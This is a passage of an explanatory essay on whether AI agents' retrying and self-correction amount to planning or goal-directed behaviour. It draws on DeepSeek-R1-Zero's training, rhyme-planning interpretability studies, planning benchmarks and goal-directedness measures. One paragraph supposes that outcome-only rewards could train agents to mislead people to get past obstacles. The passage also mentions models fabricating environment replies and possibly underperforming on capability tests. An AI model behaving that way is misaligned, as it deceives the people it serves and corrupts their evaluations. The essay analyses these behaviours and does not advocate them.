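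The training method shows how a habit can grow without a reward of its own. For each question, the program sampled 16 answers and scored each one against the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Every token in an answer gets that answer's score. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each right answer then scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the right answers and three of the wrong ones contain a "wait" followed by a new approach, those six have a combined score of about +3.5, and the other ten have about −3.5. Training then makes the model more likely to stop and reconsider, even though the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. This happens whether or not reconsidering led to the right answers, although such coincidences should tend to cancel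 out over thousands of questions.

No rule specifically rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reflection, but the training did reward answers that contained it. The reflection was also partly foreseen. DeepSeek had skipped the worked examples because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit the model, and it hoped that new ones would appear, though the particular form they took seems to have been a surprise.

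The evidence for a distinct "moment" is weaker than the name suggests. The algebra in the published excerpt is correct up to the word "wait", and the model then restarts by squaring both sides again. The excerpt omits some lines and stops before the answer, so it shows the model reconsidering its work but doesn't show it correcting a mistake.

DeepSeek also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "but" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as common. Longer answers contain more of most words, so length may explain part of this. The word "wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000 of 10,400. At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, and it reports that length and accuracy both jumped then. The higher limit may therefore explain some of the sudden change.

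DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1, the model it released for general use, on reasoning that human annotators and another model had rewritten in a conversational, first-person style, with reflection and checking included. The company says that the vivid style of this reasoning, which includes phrases like "Hmm, let me check that", mainly reflects its own engineering, and warns that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

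### Habits that came before the reward

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model, given 500 maths questions, already produced words such as "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, which suggests that reflection wasn't new in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Reflection was more frequent in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in the base model, but it wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions an attempted replication in which reflection appeared at the very start of training, and concludes that reflective behaviour alone can't define an aha moment.

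Self-correction may originate in the base model's training data. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the web pages it collected contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. It says the maths and code in the data also exposed the model to a large amount of step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning could then select from ways of reasoning that the model already sometimes produced.

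Something other than size seems to affect whether a model learns to reflect. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1 with four projects that tried to reproduce its training in small models that handle images. Two of the projects found an aha moment and two did not, although one project in each group started from the same model with 2 billion parameters. The comparison is rough because the projects may have used different tests for an aha moment.

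In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of equal size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the game Countdown with the same reinforcement learning. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama only about 30%.

The researchers then searched the models' reasoning for four habits: checking results, backtracking from a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama did. Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times as large as the small Llama, showed more of them but still rarely backtracked, so for that habit the model family mattered more than size.

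Qwen and Llama could differ in many ways besides the four habits, so Gandhi and colleagues tested the effect of the habits directly. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet using the habits to play Countdown. After the reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. It did equally well when every example reached a wrong answer, so learning correct solutions can't explain the gain. When the examples had blank reasoning or filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer output alone wasn't enough either.

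When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. As Gandhi and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that already appears in successful attempts. The formula for DeepSeek-R1-Zero implies the same, because if none of the 16 answers changes approach, scoring them can't make a change of approach more likely.

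These are small models playing one game, and the Llama examples came from it too. In a broader test, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama further on general maths web pages selected for the four habits, and it again improved as Qwen had. For models like these, checking and backtracking come from text that people or other models wrote, and the reward determines how often they appear. A model can also keep these habits without writing remarks about them. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" and tried one combination after another until one worked.

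### Whether changing course raises accuracy

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders, but the words alone don't show that reconsidering helps. Two studies from 2026 tested whether it does, and their results seem to conflict.

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained small Qwen and Llama models with DeepSeek's method and examined more than a million chains of thought from different points in the training. The tasks were maths problems, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way to free one of them. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each chain of thought abandoned one strategy for another. Only 6.31% did, and such shifts became neither more common nor more helpful as training went on.

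In maths, the smallest model's attempts were right 14% of the time with a shift and 33% without one. In crosswords, the figures were 20% and 10%, but the difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers compared attempts at the same clue. Across all tasks combined, the figures were 2.57% and 16.44%, but this comparison is misleading because about five in six of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift.

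The deficit in maths persisted in comparisons between attempts at the same problem, but this doesn't prove that changing course does harm. A model is probably more likely to change course when an attempt is already going badly, which could produce the deficit on its own. The models also improved little during training (the smallest went from 31% to 35% in maths), so the study can't establish what happens in longer and more successful training such as DeepSeek's.

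The same study found that the smallest model did better when prompted to reconsider. After it answered, the researchers asked it again with an added line that began "Wait, we need to reconsider", and its maths accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Only the second answer was right in 50,574 cases, and only the first in 23,500. Random variation between answers wouldn't raise the average, so the added line had an effect. But the line also told the model to think step by step, which might have helped as much in the original question.

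In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared first and final answers within the same attempt, which avoided the problem of comparing different attempts. They gave 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, 400 rebus puzzles, which encode a word or phrase in pictures and the arrangement of letters. A solver often has to drop one reading of the picture for another. Where the reasoning contained both a first and a final answer, every model's final answers were more accurate, with gains ranging from 0.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 11.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

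In these cases, the models turned between 3% and 23% of their wrong first answers into right ones and between 0% and 11% of their right ones into wrong ones. Depending on the model, they also failed to adopt between 8% and 60% of the better interpretations they found. In between 33% and 67% of the attempts where a model explicitly noticed a conflict between its answer and the evidence, it made no effective revision afterwards. When Guo and colleagues removed the earlier reasoning at that point, the models kept their wrong answers less often, but they found the right answer only slightly more often.

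GPT-5.6 Sol gained most, but its visible reasoning averaged only about 105 characters per puzzle, so much of its thinking may have been hidden. A final answer can also beat an early guess because the model did more work in between, without any sudden insight. Even so, the two studies can both be right. Attempts that include a change of course may succeed less often than attempts that go smoothly, even if changing course improves the attempts that need it.

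### What rewarding outcomes can produce

Chung and colleagues scored only whether an answer was right and correctly formatted. A model still got a higher reward if it kept going after a failure and tried something different, and their model learned to do better on its retries. DeepSeek's scoring rules had a similar effect within a single long answer. Developers can therefore strengthen a model's tendency to persist and switch methods without specifying either behaviour, as long as the base model already does both sometimes.

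The same reasoning applies to agents that developers reward for finishing tasks. If the automatic check covers only whether the task was finished, an agent that misled somebody to get past an obstacle receives the same reward as one that found a legitimate way round it. None of these experiments tested this, since they used maths, puzzles and function calls, but it is reasonable to expect it in any training that scores only the result.

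Such an account explains where the behaviour came from, but whether a model that keeps trying is pursuing a goal depends on how its behaviour is organized now. Similarly, natural selection explains why cats stalk birds, but a cat stalking a bird may still be trying to catch it.

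## How reacting to failure differs from planning

Planning means choosing the current step by representing later steps and their outcomes in advance. Reactive adaptation is a change of approach triggered by a failure that has already happened. When an agent fails, changes something and then succeeds, it may have been following a plan or only reacting to the failure, and the logs can be identical in both cases.

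### Five ways to fix a build

Suppose a company asks an agent to build a photo-printing program, which means turning its source code into something customers can run. The program uses an outside library to resize pictures. The agent picks version 5 of the library, and the build fails twice with the message that a function called `resize` is missing. The agent then switches to version 4, and the build succeeds. At least five processes could produce this log.

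The simplest possibility is independent retrying, which is repeated sampling within a single job. The agent chooses a version each time without using the earlier failures, and happens to choose version 5 twice and then version 4.

In local repair, the agent uses the error message. Version 4 has the `resize` function and version 5 doesn't, so the agent goes back to version 4.

The agent may instead switch to another familiar method. Programmers often deal with a broken build by going back to an older version of a library. A model trained on text about programming may do the same after a build error, whatever the message is.

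In search with lookahead, the agent compares several changes by working out where each would lead. Version 3 also has `resize`, but it would break the later step that packages the program for customers. Version 4 works in both steps, so the agent chooses it.

Finally, the agent may plan around how another agent will respond. Here, a human colleague must approve every change before the release. The agent could rewrite the program to work with version 5, but it predicts that she would reject such a large change this late and accept a one-line change that selects version 4, so it selects version 4.

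Researchers could tell these processes apart by restarting many copies of the agent just before the third attempt, changing one thing, and counting how often the copies still choose version 4. The table shows whether each change should make a difference. It assumes that an agent that models the colleague also looks ahead at the build.

| Alteration | Independent retrying | Local repair | Familiar method | Lookahead | Modelling the colleague |
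|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete all record of the failed builds | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replace the error message with one about a full disk | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make version 4 break the packaging step | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make the colleague prefer a rewrite to an older version | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Deleting the record distinguishes independent retrying from the other possibilities. The message about the disk distinguishes local repair from a familiar method, and the packaging step distinguishes both from lookahead and from modelling the colleague. Only the colleague's preference distinguishes lookahead from modelling the colleague.

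The altered fact shouldn't be too obvious. If the instructions explicitly list version 5 as a packaging requirement, the agent can choose it by following the text, without looking ahead. The test is stronger if the requirement appears only in the packaging tool's manual and the agent has to connect it to its current choice.

Real agents probably mix these processes, and many get stuck in the simpler ones. Zhao and colleagues classified what coding agents did once a run had become unrecoverable. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent mostly tried to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 further steps. In another 15%, it mostly repeated the same approach. This repetition may partly reflect the momentum effect, an agent's tendency to continue a course that already fills its context.

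*Wink* (2026) describes a mechanism that detects when a coding agent has gone wrong and sends it a correction. In a sample of runs that recovered, the agent had most often been stuck in an endless loop (39%). The most common problem in a sample of runs that didn't recover was that the agent disregarded the correction (37%).

### Signs of planning

The definition of planning suggests five tests. One is whether the agent prepares before anything has failed. In the build example, it might save a copy of the settings file before the first attempt so that it can undo its changes.

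A fixed routine can also look like planning. *Beyond Resolution Rates* describes a coding agent using Claude 4 Sonnet that studied a problem, reproduced the bug, fixed it and verified the fix, while an agent using GPT-4 created a file, searched and then edited. Reproducing a bug first is sensible preparation, but an agent may do it on every task because training made it a habit. Preparation is better evidence of planning when it suits the task and would be useless on most others.

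Agents from 2025 often prepared too little. In 58% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues annotated, the agent already had access to the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, but ignored, forgot or misread it. The most common cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption.

Another test is whether the agent avoids dead ends it has never tried. An agent that looks ahead would pass over version 3, even though that version would clear the error at once. A related test is whether the agent does extra work now for a later gain. For example, it might spend an hour rewriting the program for version 5 so that the program keeps working when support for version 4 ends.

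*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a "step-wise greedy" agent, which always takes the action with the best score on the next step alone. Suppose that choosing version 3 scores 3 for clearing the error and 0 afterwards, while rewriting the program scores −1 at first and 10 later. A greedy agent compares 3 with −1 and chooses version 3. An agent that looks one step further compares 3 + 0 with −1 + 10, rewrites the program and finishes 6 points ahead. The greedy agent's loss could be far larger, because the next-step scores contain no information about the later reward.

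In their experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered questions by following links between facts in a database. Every question had a path to its answer, but some links that scored well as a next step led away from it. The agent often took one of these traps at the first step, both when it chose one link at a time and when it kept several high-scoring paths open. It did so much less often when it simulated where each link led. When the researchers forced a correct first choice, all the methods did about equally well, and when they forced the agent into a trap, all the methods failed.

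Zehong Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not planning, which goes further than their results. Their proofs cover an agent that scores only the next step, but an agent can write out later consequences in its chain of thought before acting. Training can also make the next-step score reflect those consequences. After thousands of tasks in which a certain kind of dead end earned no reward, a model may avoid that kind without looking ahead. Avoiding a dead end is therefore better evidence of planning if the dead end is unlike any the model met in training.

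The agent could also revise its plan when a future condition changes. Suppose the build works with version 4, and the agent then learns that customers' printers will require version 5 next month. An agent that plans would start preparing for version 5 now. This is a strong test of planning because there is no failure to react to.

The remaining test is whether the agent applies a lesson to a new task. Given another project with a different library, it might check what the packaging step requires before it picks a version. Since the model's weights stay fixed, the lesson has to come from its context or its notes. Such a check would show that the agent drew a general lesson from one failure, but applying a learned rule doesn't in itself require foresight. An early version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) included problems that required a new plan after the situation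 changed, and others that required generalizing from an example plan.

A log without failures doesn't prove foresight either, because trial and error can happen inside the model. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model with 3.5 billion parameters that runs the same block of layers many times before it answers. In 32% of cases, its internal activity favoured one answer to a multiple-choice question and then switched to another, without any of this appearing in the model's text. This backtracking improved accuracy by 34%.

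### Planning ahead within a text

A model writes one token at a time, but it may still plan a sentence ahead. Rhyming verse is a convenient place to check, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. A model could improvise until the end of the line and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

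To find out whether the model used these features, the researchers altered them. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the next line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the same change had no effect at any other position. The "rabbit" feature also made the word "like" more probable, which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

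This is good evidence that one model sometimes plans a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. In the other poems, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the plan.

Later studies examined how common such planning is. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Predicting the later word from the model's activity isn't enough to show planning, because researchers could also predict the future output of a program that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6,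 and such a program doesn't plan.

In one test, Qwen-3 models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where they had to choose "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Suppressing its features for "accountant" made "an" less probable, so the model was using the word it planned to write to choose the article before it.

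The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those for a different rhyme, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed, but they made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original words did. The models seemed to begin the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme from the first line near the end.

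Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, are more optimistic. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and could change the rhyme by shifting the model's activity at the end of the first line. When they steered one model towards rhymes with "light", its line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They conclude that models with at least a billion parameters plan in this way.

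Ma and Rui (2026) help to explain the disagreement in *Where's the Plan?*. They copied a model's internal activity from a run with one rhyme into a run with another. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying it there had almost no effect, but copying it at the last word of the first line switched the rhyme effectively. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three models, so Qwen and Llama didn't rely on the information there, but on the rhyme word in the first line.

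Maar and colleagues used whichever of the two positions worked better for each model, so some of their successes may come from changing a word that the model later attends to. The changes in the middle of the line still suggest some backward planning. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the results ranged from 40% to 90% between them.

All of this planning covers very short distances. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary prose, Ma and Rui could predict the token eight places ahead no better than they could from word frequencies alone. An agent with a long job can write its plan in the chain of thought, where planning isn't limited to a single line.

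### From failed puzzles to long plans

Planning benchmarks test whether a model can write out a full plan. Many use Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the player rearranges stacks one block at a time. *PlanBench* (2022), a widely used set of such problems, reports that even GPT-4 fell short on most of its Blocksworld tests.

In the later version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 Blocksworld problems after seeing one worked example. It solved only 17 when the actions had misleading names, although the puzzle was logically the same. This suggests that GPT-4 relied more on familiar words than on the rules. In a preliminary test reported in the earlier version, people solved 78% of the problems with ordinary names.

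OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, improved on this. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), it solved 37.3% of the problems when random strings replaced the names. Fast Downward, a classical planner written specifically to search for plans, solved all of them in about a quarter of a second each, compared with nearly two minutes per problem for o1.

These results no longer describe the best models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, some with hundreds of blocks and solutions of over 1,000 steps. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks the models solved when the tasks used ordinary names and when they used random strings.

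| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

The models had to complete each plan before anything could fail, so they can't have succeeded by reacting to outside feedback. They could still have tried and dropped ideas in their chains of thought. Gemini's reasoning became much longer with random names, sometimes reaching the 65,536-token limit.

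Memory of the puzzles seems to explain little of Gemini's success. Even with random names, Gemini often identified four of the eight puzzles from their structure in its chain of thought, but it never identified the other four. Random names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognized group and from 141 to 134 in the other (calculated from the published results).

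But some of the success may come from familiar methods. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This works on any Blocksworld problem and doesn't require searching through alternatives. Sokoban is a harder test of lookahead, because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. Gemini solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Recent models can write long, valid plans, but their scores don't show how much lookahead the models used.

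In these puzzles, every action has a known effect and nobody responds to it. They can't test whether a model plans around another agent.

### Playing against an opponent

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who moves at random can't be exploited but can't exploit anyone else. Winning consistently requires predicting the opponent. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares people and models by how often they repeat their last move, switch to the move that beats it, or switch to the move that loses to it. These counts describe a player's habits well, but a fixed reaction to losing can produce the same counts as a prediction about the opponent.

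Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, looked for the rules that best explained each player's moves. They used records of 411 people playing 300-round games against 15 simple bots, and had four language models play under matching conditions. Some bots followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing the move that would have beaten the player's last one. Others looked for patterns in the player's moves and countered them.

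Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the bots with fixed rules more often than people did. They found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached similar win rates. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model from OpenAI, won less often as the games went on. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of these bots.

The researchers then used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which language models write and improve programs, to produce programs that predicted each player's next move. They chose the simplest of the programs that predicted almost as well as the best. The program for people tracked how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models used a table of how often one move followed another, and the program for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table.

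An opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time, so tracking only overall frequencies doesn't help a player predict the next move. But a player who tracks what follows rock will soon predict paper after every rock.

All the programs, including the one for people, described a level-1 player, which in game theory is someone who predicts the opponent but acts as if the opponent isn't predicting them too. In the build example, by contrast, the agent predicted how a colleague would respond to its choice. The study is evidence that recent models can predict another player, but not that they plan for how that player will respond to them.

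Players also have little reason to look further ahead in this game. A player who knows a bot's fixed rule can predict its next move equally well whatever happened in the last round, so deliberately losing a round brings no later benefit. Caroline Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses that fit the behaviour, which needn't match how the models compute their moves. The human program describes an average player and may not fit an expert.

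### Why finishing long tasks doesn't settle it

Agents now complete software jobs that would take a person many hours, which might seem to require planning. The usual measure of this ability is the 50% time horizon from METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

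According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times per task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, the curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h*, the probability is one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and β = 1, for example, an agent would complete a four-hour task 80% of the time.

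The formula doesn't account for how the agent works. The curve is fitted to the overall success rate, so an agent can't raise its horizon by succeeding in only one of eight runs. Within a single run, though, it can often try something, read the error and try again.

Suppose a job has 40 stages and each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time. An agent with one attempt per stage finishes the job with probability 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. If it sees every failure and can make up to three attempts, each stage succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and the whole job with probability 0.999⁴⁰, or about 96%. When retrying is easy, an agent can therefore finish a long job without ever planning beyond the current stage.

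This works only if the agent can see its failures and undo them. Suppose the job also begins with a choice between two designs, one of which will fail at the last stage, too late to start again. An agent that picks at random now finishes about 48% of the time. An agent that works out the consequences before choosing can get back to 96%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is reactive, while better reasoning may include planning, so the growth probably comes from improvements in both reaction and planning.

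Researchers could measure how much reacting to failure and planning each contribute to an agent's performance by varying the conditions of the same long tasks. Withholding error messages until the end would mostly hurt agents that rely on fixing mistakes after they happen, while those that don't plan ahead would be the main ones affected by making early choices irreversible.

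## What makes behaviour goal-directed

A system's behaviour is goal-directed to the degree that it is organized around bringing about a particular outcome. An agent that changes its approach after a failure seems to fit this definition, because it is still working towards the same outcome. Philosophers and psychologists have treated this pattern as a sign of purpose for more than a century, but some very simple objects show it too.

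### Fixed ends and varied means

The psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James wrote that the lover's end stays the same, while "the path may be modified indefinitely".

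In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that a goal can control behaviour through negative feedback. A system with negative feedback registers how far it is from its goal and acts to reduce the difference. A homing torpedo, for example, picks up a signal from a ship and adjusts its course as the ship moves. On this account, a machine without a mind can have a purpose.

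The philosophers R. B. Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel described two observable features of goal-directed behaviour, persistence and plasticity. Persistence means continuing towards an outcome despite obstacles, and plasticity means reaching it in different ways when conditions change. For Braithwaite, behaviour is more plastic when the system can reach the outcome from a wider range of circumstances.

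A ball in a bowl is an awkward case for both criteria because it rolls to the bottom from any starting point, by a different path each time, and returns if someone pushes it away. Nagel's answer was that the disturbance and the correction must be independent of each other. When someone pushes the ball up the side, gravity and the slope automatically produce the force that brings it back, so the two aren't independent. In a heated room, the temperature can drop without being corrected, for example if someone cuts the wire between the thermostat and the heater.

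A thermostat therefore only just passes the test. It shows persistence by keeping a room at 20 degrees when the weather changes or someone opens a window. But its only means of doing this is to switch the heater on or off, and if the heater breaks, it keeps sending the same signal.

The digger wasp is harder to classify. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp drag a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leave it at the entrance, go in to inspect the burrow and come out to pull the cricket inside. When Fabre moved the cricket slightly during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. He did this about forty times, and the wasp repeated the routine every time. Although it could deal with a cricket in the wrong place, it couldn't avoid repeating an inspection it had just made. Later writers made the wasp a standard example of mindless routine.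 They usually left out Fabre's finding that wasps in another colony pulled the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions.

An agent that sends the same failing command fifty times shows persistence without plasticity, much like the filings. Zhao and colleagues found that some agents do this. Repeating a command can be reasonable, since it may work a minute later if a server was briefly busy. An agent that adds random options to the command is changing its means, but this isn't plasticity, because the changes don't suit the obstacle. The renewal agent's special treatment of 29 February did suit the obstacle, so it is better evidence of a goal.

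Feedback from a goal also can't easily explain purpose when the goal doesn't exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of a mousehole with no mouse in it. The cat gets no signal from a mouse and can't reach one by any path, yet it seems to be trying to catch one. The same difficulty affects modern attempts to measure goal-directedness.

### What a model does and what it could do

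Persistence and plasticity depend partly on ability. An agent that can't think of a second approach will look less goal-directed than one that can, even if it is making full use of the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they calculate it as

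GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₀)

Here *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the best average result an agent with the same abilities could get. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In their Information Gathering task, a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of three, four or five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them only with a tool whose readings have a typical error of 10%. It can measure each block as often as it likes, and averaging several readings gives a better estimate. To estimate *R*ₘₐₓ, the researchers had each model measure a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by an agent that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks it estimated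 to be tallest.

With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 cm on average, and the tallest pair makes one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures blocks well enough in the separate test to build towers averaging 17.25 cm, but its actual towers average 16.35 cm. Its score is (16.35 − 15) / (17.25 − 15) = 0.6, so it has achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues used three other tasks:

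- **Cognitive Effort:** the model is told the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- **Plan and Execute:** the model must also build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each status report has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
- **Combined:** the model must measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

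Most of the eight models tested from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that involved measuring, though the gap was small enough to be uncertain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and the larger tasks' longer context didn't explain the difference. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built poorly matched towers without taking any more.

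Scores also differed from raw performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models on Plan and Execute. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model, at least on tasks involving blocks.

The researchers tried to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation by adding a line to its instructions that either told it to "really go for it" or said its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". In the Information Gathering task, the model built better towers when encouraged and worse ones when discouraged, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, it stayed well below its predicted best. This is a moderate effect in one model on one task, so it is weak evidence about how models respond to encouragement in general.

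Another test measured how models responded to a setback. When a model was building a tower of 15 blocks, the tower fell at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Models that scored higher on the main tasks were generally more likely to rebuild, although the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern. Rebuilding the same tower shows persistence but not plasticity, and persistence alone can be misleading. In the measuring test, some weaker models got stuck in a loop and kept producing the same output. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the number of measurements can't distinguish such looping from deliberate effort.

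The method assumes that models do their best on the separate tests. If a model underperforms there too, *R*ₘₐₓ will be too low and its score too high. A low score could also reflect another goal, such as brevity. Developers may train models to keep their outputs short and finish promptly, so a model that measures each block only once may be pursuing that goal effectively. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

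### How well a goal predicts behaviour

An observer who doesn't know a system's goal could ask which goal best predicts its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, into a measure called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by assuming it acts at random.

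A utility function represents the goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The next step is to work out how a system with that goal would behave, without assuming that it is perfectly competent. If *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of action *d*, the system takes that action with probability

*p*(*d*) = exp(β*U*(*d*)) / Σ exp(β*U*(*d*′))

where the sum covers all the available actions *d*′. This is the softmax formula that turns token scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/*T*. At β = 0 the system acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For each level of success, this formula gives the most random behaviour that achieves it, so it assumes as little as possible about how the system works.

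The measure uses whichever value of β fits the observed behaviour best. If the system has *n* options at each decision, then

MEG = average of Σ [ln *p*(*d*) − ln(1/*n*)]

where the sum runs over all the decisions in a run and *d* is the action actually taken.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes one way or the other. Cheese has a utility of +1 and no cheese −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best fit is β = ln 2, since exp(ln 2) = 2, exp(−ln 2) = 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A coin toss would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, a difference of 0.19. The table gives the result for other mice.

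| Chance of going towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always gets it, because the cheese's location predicts both behaviours equally well. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign on the score could mark behaviour that does worse than chance.

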